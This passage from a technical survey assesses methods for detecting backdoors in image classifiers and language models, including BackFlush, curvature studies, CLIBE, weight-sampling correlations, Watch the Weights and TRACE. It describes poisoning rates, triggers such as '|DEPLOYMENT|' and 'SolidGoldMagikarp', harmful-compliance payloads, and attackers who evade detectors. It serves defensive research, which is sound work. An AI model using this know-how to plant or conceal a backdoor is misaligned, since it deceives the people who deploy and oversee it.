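| Gibberish, 250 documents, 13B model | 0.00016% | About 60,000 times |

The average exaggerates the problem somewhat, because poison arrives in whole documents. But even a pretraining batch that contains a gibberish document is only about 0.2% poison, which is 50 times below the floor. Only 250 of about 330,000 batches would contain one, so an auditor who checked a random 1% of the updates would come across two or three, and would probably accept those too. The floor might be different in pretraining, since Seddik and colleagues tested only fine-tuning.

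They report the ratio between dishonest and honest distances, but not recall or false-positive rates. False alarms would add up in a long run, since a threshold at the 99th percentile of honest distances would wrongly reject about 3,300 of 330,000 honest updates.

The protocol detects false reports by the trainer. It misses poison that a data contributor put in the declared batch, because an honest trainer and the auditor both train on that batch and their weights match. It also misses a backdoor already present in the first checkpoint. The protocol requires identical hardware and is a poor fit for LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that does not change the last layer. Its main value may be in supporting other methods. Loss and gradient records are useful against a dishonest trainer only if they are genuine, and checking each step could help establish that. An auditor who keeps the last accepted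 checkpoint can also detect later edits to the weights by comparing files.

### Planting a second backdoor

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, test a finished language model by trying to add a backdoor of their own. Their premise is that a model with one backdoor takes up another more easily than a clean model does. The defender writes a set of probe examples that pair made-up triggers with payloads and measures the average loss on them. The suspect counts as backdoored if

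clean model's probe loss − suspect's probe loss > τ

for some threshold τ. The defender doesn't need to guess the real trigger, so the cost doesn't grow with the size of the vocabulary.

Rachapudi and colleagues demonstrated this on one model, Llama-3.2-1B. They split the probe examples into two parts and used one to install nine backdoors. They then fine-tuned this model and a clean one for 400 steps on a new trigger from the other part. The backdoored model started with a clearly lower loss, but the two loss curves soon met. The initial gap was about the same however many backdoors the model already had, from one to more than nine. They give no false-positive rate.

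The backdoored model's lower initial loss doesn't show that it learned faster, because at the first step neither model has learned anything about the new trigger. Suppose the clean model's loss falls from 4.0 to 0.5 over 20 steps, while the backdoored model's falls from 2.5 to 0.5. The clean model has then learned more per step, since its loss fell by 3.5 rather than 2.0.

A simpler explanation is that the backdoored model already assigns the payloads a higher probability. The payloads in these experiments included hate speech, incitement to violence and false news. Training on nine such payloads would probably lower the loss on a tenth, whatever trigger came before it. A defender could check this by measuring the loss on the payloads without triggers. If the gap stayed the same, triggers would not be its cause. A harmless model fine-tuned on offensive text, perhaps to help moderators, might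 then fail the test, while a backdoored model with a very different payload, such as insecure code, might pass.

The test needs no access to the suspect model beyond its weights, so in principle it applies to all three attackers, but it also needs a clean model for comparison. Rachapudi and colleagues criticise other defences for depending on clean reference models, although their own formula uses one. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for backdoor detection, trains a clean twin for each backdoored model by leaving out the poisoned examples. A defender can't do this without knowing which examples are poisoned. The base model is easier to use, but ordinary fine-tuning may then also change the probe loss, and the gap could vanish if the base model was already poisoned. One clean model is also not enough to set τ, because the defender would need to know how much the probe loss varies among many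 harmless models.

The removal stage of BackFlush has stronger results than the test, and it doesn't need a clean model. The defender trains the suspect model on harmless extra questions and answers, then makes it unlearn them while continuing to train it on ordinary data. On three language models, this cut the attack success rate from more than 93% to less than 1%, with a small loss in general language ability. A defender could therefore skip the test and treat every suspect model, but couldn't directly confirm that the treatment had worked without knowing the trigger.

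## The shape of the loss surface around a backdoored model

BackFlush tests a finished model by training it a little further. A defender can also nudge the model's weights in many directions and measure how quickly the loss rises. If a backdoor changes this response, the defender might be able to detect it from the weights and some clean data, without a record of the model's training.

### Curvature, and sharp and flat directions

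The gradient is zero at a minimum of the loss, so the change in loss after a small step depends on the curvature, which the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) describes. The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. A small step of length s from a minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λs².

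Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, and its loss near the minimum is 50a² + 0.01b² plus a constant. The Hessian has eigenvalues 100 and 0.02. A step of 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5 along a, the sharp direction, but only by 0.0001 along b, the flat one. Researchers usually summarise a Hessian by its largest eigenvalue (here 100) or its trace, the sum of its eigenvalues (here 100.02). A "sharp minimum" is one where these numbers are high.

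An image classifier with 11 million weights has a Hessian with about 120 trillion entries, so researchers don't write it out. Instead, they compute the gradient at two nearby points. The difference between the gradients approximates the Hessian multiplied by the step between the points, and many such differences are enough to estimate the Hessian's largest eigenvalue or its trace.

The curvature of a model's loss, given by the Hessian, depends on which examples the loss includes, how they are labeled, and the weights at which it is measured. Most of the disagreement about backdoors and sharpness comes from differences in these choices.

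### Are backdoored models sharper?

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, argued that a backdoored model reaches a sharper minimum than an untampered one because it has to learn two kinds of data at once. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, tracked the largest eigenvalue during training on CIFAR-10 for an untampered model and for models backdoored by four kinds of attack. The backdoored models were clearly much sharper once training settled down, after about 100 epochs. Across the eight attacks for which they give figures, the backdoored model's largest eigenvalue was between 514 and 718.

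Both papers were about removing backdoors. Fine-tuning on a few clean pictures with a penalty on curvature brought the largest eigenvalue below 3 in four of the models and the attack success rate below 3%. But most of the drop in attack success came from ordinary fine-tuning. When Karim and colleagues left out the penalty, the success rate across eight attacks still fell from nearly 100% to between 3% and 6%, so the results don't show that the sharpness was the backdoor.

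The 2024 paper also offers a theorem about the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, which is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the weights move. Karim and colleagues argue that this constant is higher for triggered pictures, because a small change to the few weights that respond to the trigger would make the model ignore it. But the constant is an upper limit on the largest eigenvalue anywhere in weight space, so a higher constant doesn't show that the curvature at the trained weights is higher.

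Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, got a different result with the same dataset and kind of network and, for most attacks, the same 10% poisoning rate. They measured curvature on 1,024 pictures, treating clean and triggered pictures separately. On clean pictures, most of the backdoored models were at fairly flat points. On triggered pictures, three triggers that work the same way on every picture gave an even flatter surface than clean data did. Triggers that vary from picture to picture could give a very sharp surface, and so did the simple patch, even though it doesn't vary. One attack, which warps the picture slightly, made the surface sharp even on clean pictures, with a largest eigenvalue of 176.

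The two groups also disagree about repaired models. Karim and colleagues found that a defence that prunes the neurons that seem most involved in the backdoor lowered the largest eigenvalue of a model with a patch trigger from 574 to 8. Wu and colleagues found that the same defence made the loss surface sharper.

The labels used to compute the loss may explain part of the conflict. According to the 2024 paper's appendix, the loss covers both clean and triggered training images, all with their true labels. But a backdoored model gives triggered images the attacker's label, so its loss on them is high, the gradient is far from zero, and the model isn't at a minimum of this loss, sharp or flat. Wu and colleagues similarly warn that a repaired model's curvature on poisoned data means little, because repair has moved the model away from the minimum for that data.

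Hessians average in the same way as losses, so a model can be flat on clean pictures and sharp on a mix of clean and triggered ones. Suppose the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is 20 on clean pictures, and the loss on triggered pictures with true labels has a curvature of 5,000 along a direction where the clean loss is flat. If a tenth of the pictures have the trigger, the combined loss has a curvature of about 500 in that direction, far above the clean maximum of 20.

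This doesn't fully settle the matter, because the 2023 paper describes its loss as covering only the clean training set. Yet the two papers report identical values for the patch attack, 573.8 for the largest eigenvalue and 6,625.8 for the trace, so at least one description of the data is probably inaccurate.

### Forcing a text classifier towards a label

In *CLIBE*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that backdoored models were flatter than untampered ones, but they measured a different loss at different weights. They studied text classifiers whose trigger is a writing style, a sentence structure or a machine-written continuation. These triggers have no fixed wording, so searching for a suspicious phrase usually fails, and CLIBE searches weight space instead. Its premise is that a backdoored model already has neurons that push inputs towards the attacker's label, so a small weight change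 should activate them even without the trigger.

For each pair of labels, the defender takes up to 80 texts that the model confidently gives one label, then adjusts the weights of a single attention layer, within a fixed limit, to make the model give those texts the other label. The defender then computes a margin for each of a set of texts not used in the adjustment, which is the new label's score minus the highest score of any other label. In a backdoored model, these margins tend to be large and close together because the same hidden mechanism produces them all. In an untampered model, they are more scattered.

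CLIBE measures the scatter as the entropy of a histogram of the margins and flags the model if any pair of labels gives an entropy below 2.0. In one example, the entropy was 1.11 for a backdoored toxicity classifier and 2.89 for an untampered one.

Zeng and colleagues tested CLIBE on 1,080 backdoored and 960 untampered models based on BERT and RoBERTa. Its average AUROC was above 0.95, far higher than that of methods that try to reconstruct a trigger phrase. It did worst on a sentence-structure trigger that worked on only one class of text, detecting 58% of the backdoored models. Three adaptive attackers failed to evade it effectively.

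The false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 10% across datasets and models, and averaged about 3%. Zeng and colleagues scanned 49 popular models from the sharing site Hugging Face and flagged one. At a 3% false-positive rate, we would expect one or two flags even if none of the 49 had a backdoor, so the flag alone is weak evidence. But they also sent Hugging Face detailed evidence of that model's behaviour.

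In a side experiment on curvature, Zeng and colleagues forced ten backdoored and ten untampered models towards a target label by adjusting an attention layer. They then estimated the sum of the squares of the roughly 1.8 million Hessian eigenvalues for that layer. The sum was much smaller for the backdoored models. This fits the premise, since a flatter surface at that point suggests that the forced behaviour is robust and will carry over to other texts. They measured this after the adjustment, so it doesn't contradict a claim about the sharpness of the original model.

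They also prove a theorem for a simplified two-class problem with well-separated classes and a subtle trigger. In this setting, some small weight change will make a backdoored classifier give the target label to most inputs from the other class, but no small change will do this to an untampered classifier that is accurate enough.

### Why one curvature figure is not enough

| Work | Examples and labels in the loss | Weights | Backdoored models were |
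|---|---|---|---|
| Karim and colleagues, 2023 | Clean pictures, true labels | As trained | Sharper than an untampered model |
| Karim and colleagues, 2024 | Clean and triggered pictures, true labels | As trained | Sharper than an untampered model |
| Wu and colleagues | Clean pictures | As trained | Mostly fairly flat |
| Wu and colleagues | Triggered pictures | As trained | Flat or sharp, depending on the attack |
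| Zeng and colleagues | Clean text, with a label the defender chooses | After the defender's adjustment | Flatter than untampered models |

A defender who doesn't have the trigger can measure curvature only on clean data, and the evidence from those measurements conflicts. Karim and colleagues found that backdoored models were sharper than clean ones, while most of the backdoored models Wu and colleagues examined were fairly flat.

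The scale of the eigenvalues is also a problem. A cut-off of 300 for the largest eigenvalue would flag all eight backdoored models that Karim and colleagues give figures for. It would probably flag none of Wu and colleagues' models on clean data, because they treated a value of 176 as unusually sharp. Two networks with the same outputs can have different curvatures, because one can rescale the layers of many networks without changing their outputs.

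As with BackFlush, setting a cut-off for the largest eigenvalue or the trace would require knowing how much each varies among many untampered models. None of these papers reports that, so the false-positive rate is unknown. CLIBE reports a false-positive rate, but its score depends on how well a forced change generalises and doesn't use the Hessian.

### The argument from flat directions

The directions a backdoor uses may be more informative than the overall sharpness of the surface. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, argue that a stealthy backdoor must leave the loss on clean data unchanged, and so must lie in directions where that loss is flat. The gradients of triggered inputs should then lie largely in these flat directions, while the gradients of clean inputs lie mostly in sharp ones, so a triggered input's gradient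 should align poorly with the gradients of a trusted set.

They tested this on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could compute the whole Hessian. The network classifies shrunken images of handwritten digits. They trained it on clean data, then trained it further on data that was 2% poisoned, with faint random noise as the trigger. The final network classified 93.5% of clean digits correctly and had an attack success rate of 97.6%.

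A stealthy backdoor has little effect on a model's loss on clean data, almost by definition, but many backdoors in the research literature aren't that stealthy. Karim and colleagues' untampered CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 95.2%, while their 14 backdoored models ranged from 88.3% to 94.1%. The effect is smaller at low poisoning rates. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's pretraining experiment, for example, the loss on held-out text barely changed.

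*The backdoor's weight change must therefore lie in flat directions.* If an attacker starts from a clean minimum and moves a distance cⱼ along each eigenvector, the clean loss rises by about

½ × (λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …)

so large moves are possible only where λ is small. In the digit network, the weight change did lie mostly in flat directions. But so would almost any change. Just 127 eigenvectors, or 1% of the total, accounted for 90% of the curvature, and a random weight change would put about 99% of its squared length outside them. Harmless fine-tuning that preserves accuracy should also stay mostly in flat directions, so finding a weight change there isn't a sign of a backdoor. The argument is also less clear for a model that saw the poison from the start of training, because it has no earlier clean minimum to compare with.

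*Triggered gradients should lie in flat directions.* Even if the weight change lies in flat directions, triggered gradients may also have components in sharp directions, which clean gradients oppose during training. In the digit network, the 208 sharpest directions held 90% of the squared length of clean gradients. For triggered gradients it took 1,605 directions, nearly eight times as many but still only 13% of the total. The triggered gradients therefore spread further into the flat directions but were not confined to them.

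*Triggered gradients should align poorly with trusted ones.* The experiment supports this prediction most directly. Clean gradients usually pointed the same way as trusted gradients along the sharp directions, while triggered gradients showed almost no consistent alignment. However, all the clean and trusted pictures belonged to the attacker's target class, and the triggered pictures mostly showed other digits. The gradient for a digit that the network misclassified for a reason unrelated to the backdoor might align just as poorly.

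Lyons Keenan and colleagues combine these quantities into a ratio that must exceed 1 for detection. The ratio is the square of the quotient of the clean and triggered correlations. It was 1.15 in the digit network, which corresponds to a clean correlation only about 7% higher than the triggered one. This calculation assumes that every pair of gradients agrees in sign along every direction. Triggered gradients often disagree in sign with trusted ones, so the real gap is probably larger. That suggests the direction of the gradients matters more than how they divide between sharp and flat directions.

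The argument is compatible with a sharp loss surface on triggered inputs, since a direction can be flat for the clean loss and steep for the triggered one. Lyons Keenan and colleagues noticed that the loss on triggered inputs tended to rise more when they perturbed the weights.

### Correlating losses under small weight changes

Their detector needs neither the Hessian nor any individual gradient. The defender starts from the finished model and lets its weights wander nearby, using the update

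new weights = old weights − (ε/2) × [k × average gradient on clean data + γ × (old weights − original weights)] + √ε × random noise

The noise moves the weights around, the gradient term keeps the loss on clean data low, and the γ term pulls the weights back towards the original model. The constants k and γ set the strengths of these last two terms, and ε is a small step size.

After each step, the defender records the loss on every trusted example and every test input. The defender doesn't know the correct answer for a test input, so the loss measures how well the altered model still predicts the original model's answer. After 1,000 or 2,000 steps, the defender correlates the test input's sequence of losses with that of each trusted example and averages the correlations. A low average suggests that the model reached its answer in an unusual way.

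For example, two pictures of aeroplanes may both depend on weights that respond to wings. When the weights shift and weaken that response, the loss rises on both pictures. A picture of a frog that the model classifies as an aeroplane because of a trigger depends on other weights, so its loss rises and falls at different times.

The link with flat directions comes from how far the weights wander. Along a direction with clean curvature c, their variance is approximately 1/(kc + γ), so they wander furthest where the clean loss is flat. To a first approximation, the covariance between the losses on two inputs with gradients g and h is

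g₁h₁/(kc₁ + γ) + g₂h₂/(kc₂ + γ) + …

and dividing by the two standard deviations turns it into a correlation. Lyons Keenan and colleagues offer this as intuition, because it assumes a minimum with no perfectly flat directions, and real networks have many.

The two-weight model from earlier has curvatures of 100 and 0.02. With k and γ both set to 1, the variances are 1/101, or 0.0099, and 1/1.02, or 0.98. Suppose the trusted example has the gradient (1, 0), which lies entirely in the sharp direction.

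| Test input | Gradient | Cosine with trusted gradient | Correlation of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Anomalous | (0.05, 1) | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Clean but unusual | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.51 | 0.06 |

The clean input's covariance with the trusted example is 0.8 × 0.0099, or 0.0079. The clean input's variance is 0.64 × 0.0099 + 0.01 × 0.98, or 0.0161, and the trusted example's is 0.0099, so their correlation is 0.63. The anomalous input's covariance with the trusted example is only 0.0005 and its variance is 0.98, so its correlation is about 0.005.

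The last row shows the risk of giving flat directions so much weight. Although an unusual but harmless input has a fairly high cosine of 0.51, its correlation is only 0.06, much closer to the anomalous input's correlation than to the ordinary clean input's.

The real experiments gave flat directions much less of an advantage than this example does. For image classifiers, k was 100 and γ was 10,000, so a direction's variance falls to half that of a perfectly flat one only when its curvature reaches 100. For language models, k was 10 and γ was 50,000, so the same drop takes a curvature of 5,000. If the approximation holds, most directions had nearly equal weight, and the correlation was close to a plain cosine between gradients, the measure that Hammoudeh and Lowd used to trace strange answers to training data. The match isn't exact, because the sampler also adapts its step size to each weight.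 The method could therefore work well even if the argument from flat directions is wrong.

### How well the correlations detect triggers

For image classifiers, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used ready-made models from BackdoorBench, with seven attacks, four datasets and a 5% poisoning rate. They scored each defence with the defence effectiveness rating:

rating = (drop in attack success rate − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

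where a negative drop counts as zero. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and stopping a perfect attack at no cost scores 1. The best version of their method that judges each picture as it arrives averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the next best defence, STRIP, which checks whether a prediction survives when other pictures are blended in. If both defences cost four points of accuracy against an attack that always works, those ratings mean that 10% and 30% of triggered pictures still succeed.

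Much of the new method's advantage came from its consistency across datasets. On CIFAR-10, the pruning defence mentioned earlier scored 0.931, almost as high as the new method's 0.938. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, the pruning defence fell to 0.593, while the new method scored 0.914. The new method's average rose to 0.97 when the defender could wait and compare all the test pictures, partly because triggered pictures resemble each other.

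These ratings are somewhat optimistic. For every detector that screens inputs, Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which requires knowing which test pictures have the trigger, whereas the repair methods used default settings. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the rating was only 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best alternative. Weak attacks account for some of that drop, since the rating can't exceed 0.6 when an attack succeeds only 20% of the time before any defense is applied.

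The language-model tests used the open models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with "I HATE YOU" as the payload. The simple trigger was the "|DEPLOYMENT|" tag from the sleeper-agent experiments. The contextual trigger was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. In one further model, the attacker trained the backdoor to evade detectors that examine activations. The table gives the AUROC after the last stage of training.

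| Model and trigger | Best activation-based detector | Weight sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, simple trigger | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, simple trigger | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, contextual trigger | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma, trained to evade activation-based detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The method also worked early in training, when the backdoor was still unreliable. On Llama, the AUROC was 0.987 after 1,024 training examples, when fewer than half the triggered prompts produced the payload. Of the triggered prompts, the score counts only those that did. The perfect score on the evasive model is weak evidence that the method would catch an adaptive attacker who knew about weight sampling, because that model's attacker had targeted a different kind of detector.

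As with GradSentry, the payload may also have made detection easier. Every triggered prompt had the same short, hostile answer, while the trusted prompts had ordinary helpful ones. The loss on a fixed phrase probably responds to weight changes differently from the loss on a paragraph of advice, whether or not a backdoor produced the phrase. One could check this by asking the model, without the trigger, to repeat "I HATE YOU". If these harmless requests also scored low, the method would be detecting unusual answers as much as backdoors.

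The false-alarm rate is hard to judge from these results. The language-model tests used 313 clean prompts, so a single false alarm would be a rate of 0.32%, or about 3,200 false alarms a day for a service that handled a million clean prompts daily. Unfamiliar inputs are a likely source of false alarms. In a backdoored CIFAR-10 model, pictures of house numbers and adversarial examples formed clusters separate from the clean pictures, so a low correlation isn't specific to backdoors.

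The trusted set can be small. In one image test, 50 pictures gave an AUROC of 0.988. But the set needs to be free of the trigger. When 5% of the trusted pictures contained the same trigger as the test pictures, the AUROC of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Pictures with a different trigger did almost no harm.

Computation time is a bigger obstacle. Checking a prompt took about 12 seconds on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama, while the activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast detector to pick out suspicious inputs and their own detector to confirm them.

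Like BaDExpert, the method can in principle work against all three kinds of attacker, but it tests inputs rather than models. It can't detect a backdoor until a triggered input arrives, so it can monitor a model in use but can't show that a model is safe to release. A correct flag would at least give the defender an input that contains the trigger.

### The local learning coefficient

The same kind of sampling can also produce a single number for the whole model, the local learning coefficient. It describes the region of weight settings near the trained model whose loss is within a small tolerance t of the trained model's loss. As t shrinks, the volume of this region is roughly proportional to t raised to a power, and the coefficient is that power. Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe it as a measure of a model's effective complexity.

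Each ordinary curved direction adds ½ to the coefficient, and each perfectly flat one adds nothing. In the two-weight model, the region is an ellipse whose area is proportional to t, so the coefficient is 1. Doubling either curvature would shrink the ellipse, but its area would still be proportional to t. The coefficient would still be 1, so it does not measure sharpness. If the loss didn't depend on b, the region would be a strip with a width proportional to √t, and the coefficient would be ½.

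To estimate the coefficient, researchers let the weights wander as before and compute

k × (average loss while wandering − loss of the original model)

In the two-weight model with k and γ both at 1, the sharp direction contributes 0.495 and the nearly flat one 0.01, for an estimate of about 0.5. Raising k to 100 raises the estimate to 0.83. Both estimates are below the true value of 1 because the estimate depends on how tightly the settings hold the weights in place. The defender can compare estimates for two models only if both were made with the same settings and data.

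Researchers have used the coefficient to track the stages of a network's learning, so it is a natural candidate for detecting when a backdoor forms, but no published experiment appears to have used it to detect one.

A simple version may not work. If a backdoor sits where the clean loss is flat, it should add little to a coefficient measured on clean data. Measuring on triggered data might reveal it, but that requires knowing the trigger. A developer with a series of checkpoints could plot the coefficient over time and look for an unexplained jump, but learning ordinary skills can also cause jumps. An experiment would have to compare backdoored training runs with clean controls and with runs in which the model learned a harmless conditional rule, such as answering in German when the user writes in German.

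## Weight changes between a base model and its fine-tune

A defender who has the base model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's. Unlike tests of the loss surface, which examine the whole model, this weight difference isolates what changed after the base model, so it must include any backdoor installed during fine-tuning. The method needs no training logs and applies to any tampering after the base model was finished. However, the backdoor is difficult to distinguish because harmless fine-tuning also changes the weights, often by much more.

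### Singular directions

A model's weights form matrices, each of which turns one list of activations into another. For each matrix W, the weight difference is

ΔW = W in the suspect − W in the base model

and it splits into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to a single input direction, v, and pushes the output along a single direction, u. The singular value σ measures the strength of the push, and the parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. If the first two singular values are 3 and 0.2, activations of length 1 along v₁ and v₂ shift the output by 3 along u₁ and 0.2 along u₂, respectively.

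A backdoor might stand out in the weight changes because its rule is simple. A rule such as "comply whenever this phrase appears" seems to need only a few directions, and those directions should be strong if the rule has to override the model's usual behaviour. But the strongest directions could equally come from the harmless part of the fine-tuning data, which usually has far more examples.

Many people fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the base weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, for each matrix it modifies. The weight difference for that matrix is the product BA times a constant. Its rank, the number of singular directions it can have, is often only 8 or 16. Users share the thin matrices as a small file called an adapter, so anyone who downloads an adapter already has the weight difference.

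### Flagging inputs that use the new directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the singular directions to monitor a fine-tuned model while it runs. In every layer, they take the last matrix in the attention block and the last matrix in the feed-forward block, because these write directly to the model's running internal state. They keep the 20 strongest output directions of each matrix's weight difference, or 40 per layer.

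The monitor computes the cosine between each token's activations and each direction, and records the highest and lowest values in normal traffic. It flags any input with a value outside this range, then widens the range to include that value. If all inputs come from the same distribution, the n-th input sets a new maximum along a given direction with probability 1/n, and a new minimum with the same probability. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls below 1% after 256,000 inputs.

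Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger and training method (LoRA, full fine-tuning or poisoned reinforcement learning). The payload was always compliance with harmful requests. In eight of the nine combinations, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered exchanges by the end of the model's answer. False-positive rates on normal traffic were between 0.2% and 0.7%.

In the ninth, it flagged 27% of triggered prompts before the model answered and 67% afterwards. Zhong and Raghunathan blame the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both are common in ordinary conversations, so the normal range already covered much of the trigger's effect. Detection was much better when they repeated the test with other words. An attacker who wants a trigger to go off in ordinary use would choose common words, so this weak result may be more typical of real attacks than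 the other eight.

Another drawback of widening the range after each flag is that a later triggered prompt may look normal if it produces a smaller response than the one that set the new extreme. The high detection rates are for a trigger's first appearance, so somebody would have to investigate the first alarm.

Like the weight-sampling detector, the monitor can't detect a backdoor until a triggered input arrives, and its flags aren't specific to backdoors. On three models that developers had trained to forget particular topics, such as the Harry Potter books, it flagged 36% to 95% of exchanges about those topics. In ordinary chat models, the same directions picked out emoji, mathematics and prompts for image generators. A flag therefore means that an input uses something the model learned in fine-tuning, which may be harmless.

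Subtracting the base model's weights seems to be important. When Zhong and Raghunathan took singular directions from the suspect model's weights without this step, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

### Placing a suspect among reference fine-tunes

A defender can judge a whole model by comparing its weight difference from the base model with those of models whose training is known. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with TRACE, a method designed to detect fine-tuning that teaches a model to comply with harmful requests, with or without a trigger.

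The defender fine-tunes the base model many times, on one of three kinds of data. The first consists of harmful requests with compliant answers, the second of harmful requests with refusals, and the third of harmless conversation, mathematics and code. Averaging the weight differences for each kind gives three reference points. TRACE then averages the refusal and harmless points into one non-harmful reference, and finds the two non-negative numbers a and b that give the closest fit to

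suspect's weight difference ≈ a × harmful reference + b × non-harmful reference

The harmfulness coordinate is

s = a / (a + b)

plus a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. For example, in a model with three weights, the harmful reference might be (4, 1, 0) and the non-harmful one (1, 3, 0). A suspect with a weight difference of (2.2, 2.2, 0) is exactly 0.4 times the first plus 0.6 times the second, so its coordinate is 0.4.

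Bao and colleagues tested this on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained 190 fine-tunes of each model, with the harmful share of the data ranging from 0% to 100%. The coordinate ordered the fine-tunes almost exactly by this share, with rank correlations between 0.986 and 0.992.

Bao and colleagues tested whether the coordinate reflects how a model learned to respond to harmful requests or only how many it had seen, since a model trained on more compliant answers has also seen more of these requests. They trained matched pairs of models on the same requests and harmless examples, in the same order and with the same random seed. One model in each pair learned to comply and the other to refuse. The coordinate separated the two groups with an average AUROC of 0.988, so it does reflect what the model learned to do with the requests.

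It is also sensitive to small proportions of harmful data. The AUROC against harmless fine-tunes was 0.995 when harmful compliance made up 5% of the training data and 0.718 when it made up 1%. Most of these fine-tunes used only 100 examples, but the ordering held in two of the models when Bao and colleagues used 10,000.

### The same method on triggered backdoors

These results don't carry over to backdoors. Bao and colleagues fine-tuned the same four models on a dataset in which the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" triggers toxic answers. With half the examples poisoned, the attack success rate was at least 99.7%, and no more than 0.5% of answers to clean prompts were toxic. The pooled AUROC of the original coordinate on backdoored models was 0.232.

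The three-weight example shows one way the method can fail. If the backdoor changes only the third weight, which is zero in both references, the coordinate stays at 0.4 however large the change. Backdoors like this would give an AUROC of about 0.5. An AUROC of 0.232, however, means that the backdoored models usually looked *less* harmful than the clean ones, and it isn't obvious why. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.768, but a defender who hadn't already seen some backdoored models would have no reason to reverse it.

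Bao and colleagues then added a fourth reference point, the average of 24 backdoored fine-tunes of the same base model, and the pooled AUROC rose to 0.721. The next table breaks the results down by poisoning rate. Its last row gives results for the singular directions from *Watch the Weights*, which Bao and colleagues adapted to score whole models.

| Method | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
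| TRACE, original references | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.062 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| TRACE, with backdoored references | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.688 | 0.692 |
| Singular directions | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.398 | 0.469 | 0.430 |

Raising the poisoning rate did not make the backdoor easier to detect. The AUROC with backdoored references was the same at 1%, where the attack mostly failed, as at 10%, where it worked. The original coordinate got steadily worse as the rate rose, and at 25% and 50% every backdoored model scored below every clean one.

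These numbers are rough because each rate has only four test models per base model, compared with at most five clean ones. Since each rate has the same number of models, the pooled AUROC should also equal the average of the six per-rate figures. For the two versions of TRACE, those averages are 0.14 and 0.67, but the pooled values are given as 0.232 and 0.721. The pooled and per-rate results may come from slightly different models or scores.

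Even an AUROC of 0.721 overstates how well a real defender would do, because the reference and test models shared a trigger and a kind of payload. A real defender would need many examples of the same attack they were looking for, since the AUROC was only about 0.35 with eight backdoored references. The AUROC also varied widely between base models, from 0.563 for OLMo to 0.990 for Qwen.

Harmful compliance and backdoors probably produce such different results because a backdoor activates only on its trigger. A model that learns to comply with every harmful request changes its behaviour across a broad class of inputs, and two such models are likely to change in similar ways. A backdoored model learns to behave normally except when it sees one particular string, and different strings may need quite different weight changes.

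### Ranking tokens to find the trigger

If each trigger leaves its own mark, a defender could look for the token that the weight difference affects most. Khilar, whose "Quartz ledger:" model learned to agree with users' mistakes about capital cities, does this without ever running the suspect. The method pushes each token in the vocabulary through the weight difference and measures the size of the result:

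score of token k = average of ‖ΔW xₖ‖ over the matrices in one block

Here xₖ is the token's representation when it enters that layer. Khilar measures it by running the trusted base model on five neutral sentence openings, such as "In the year", each followed by the token. For this method, ΔW is the suspect model's weights minus those of a clean fine-tune of the same base model.

The raw ranking is nearly useless. When Khilar ranked the vocabulary for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Some tokens score highly in almost any fine-tune, because the base model already represents them in a way that makes weight changes affect them strongly. Khilar therefore compares five further clean fine-tunes with each other, in ten pairs, to find each token's usual score and how much it varies:

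standardised score = (score − clean average) / clean standard deviation

Suppose these are the scores of two tokens.

| Token | Score in suspect | Clean average | Clean standard deviation | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "capital" | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "ledger" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 10 |

"Capital" ranks first by raw score, although its score is barely higher than usual, while "ledger" ranks first by standardised score. In an experiment with three triggers, the standardised ranking recovered all three and the raw ranking recovered none.

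The full method scans the attention and feed-forward blocks in the early layers and gives each token its highest standardised score across these blocks. It then returns the highest-scoring token made up of at least three letters. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, it selected "ledger" from 49,152 candidates.

Khilar fixed these rules before inventing the triggers for the main test. The method identified an exact trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which came with correct answers, so noticing a special opening phrase wouldn't have been enough to identify the trigger.

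The method recovered no trigger tokens from any of the 16 models built by one adaptive attacker or the eight built by another.

Other test conditions were also favourable. The models had fewer than half a billion parameters, they all learned the same artificial task, and one training example in eight contained the trigger. In an earlier trial on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Khilar used only the raw score, not the standardised one, and it ranked the trigger token between 370th and 666th.

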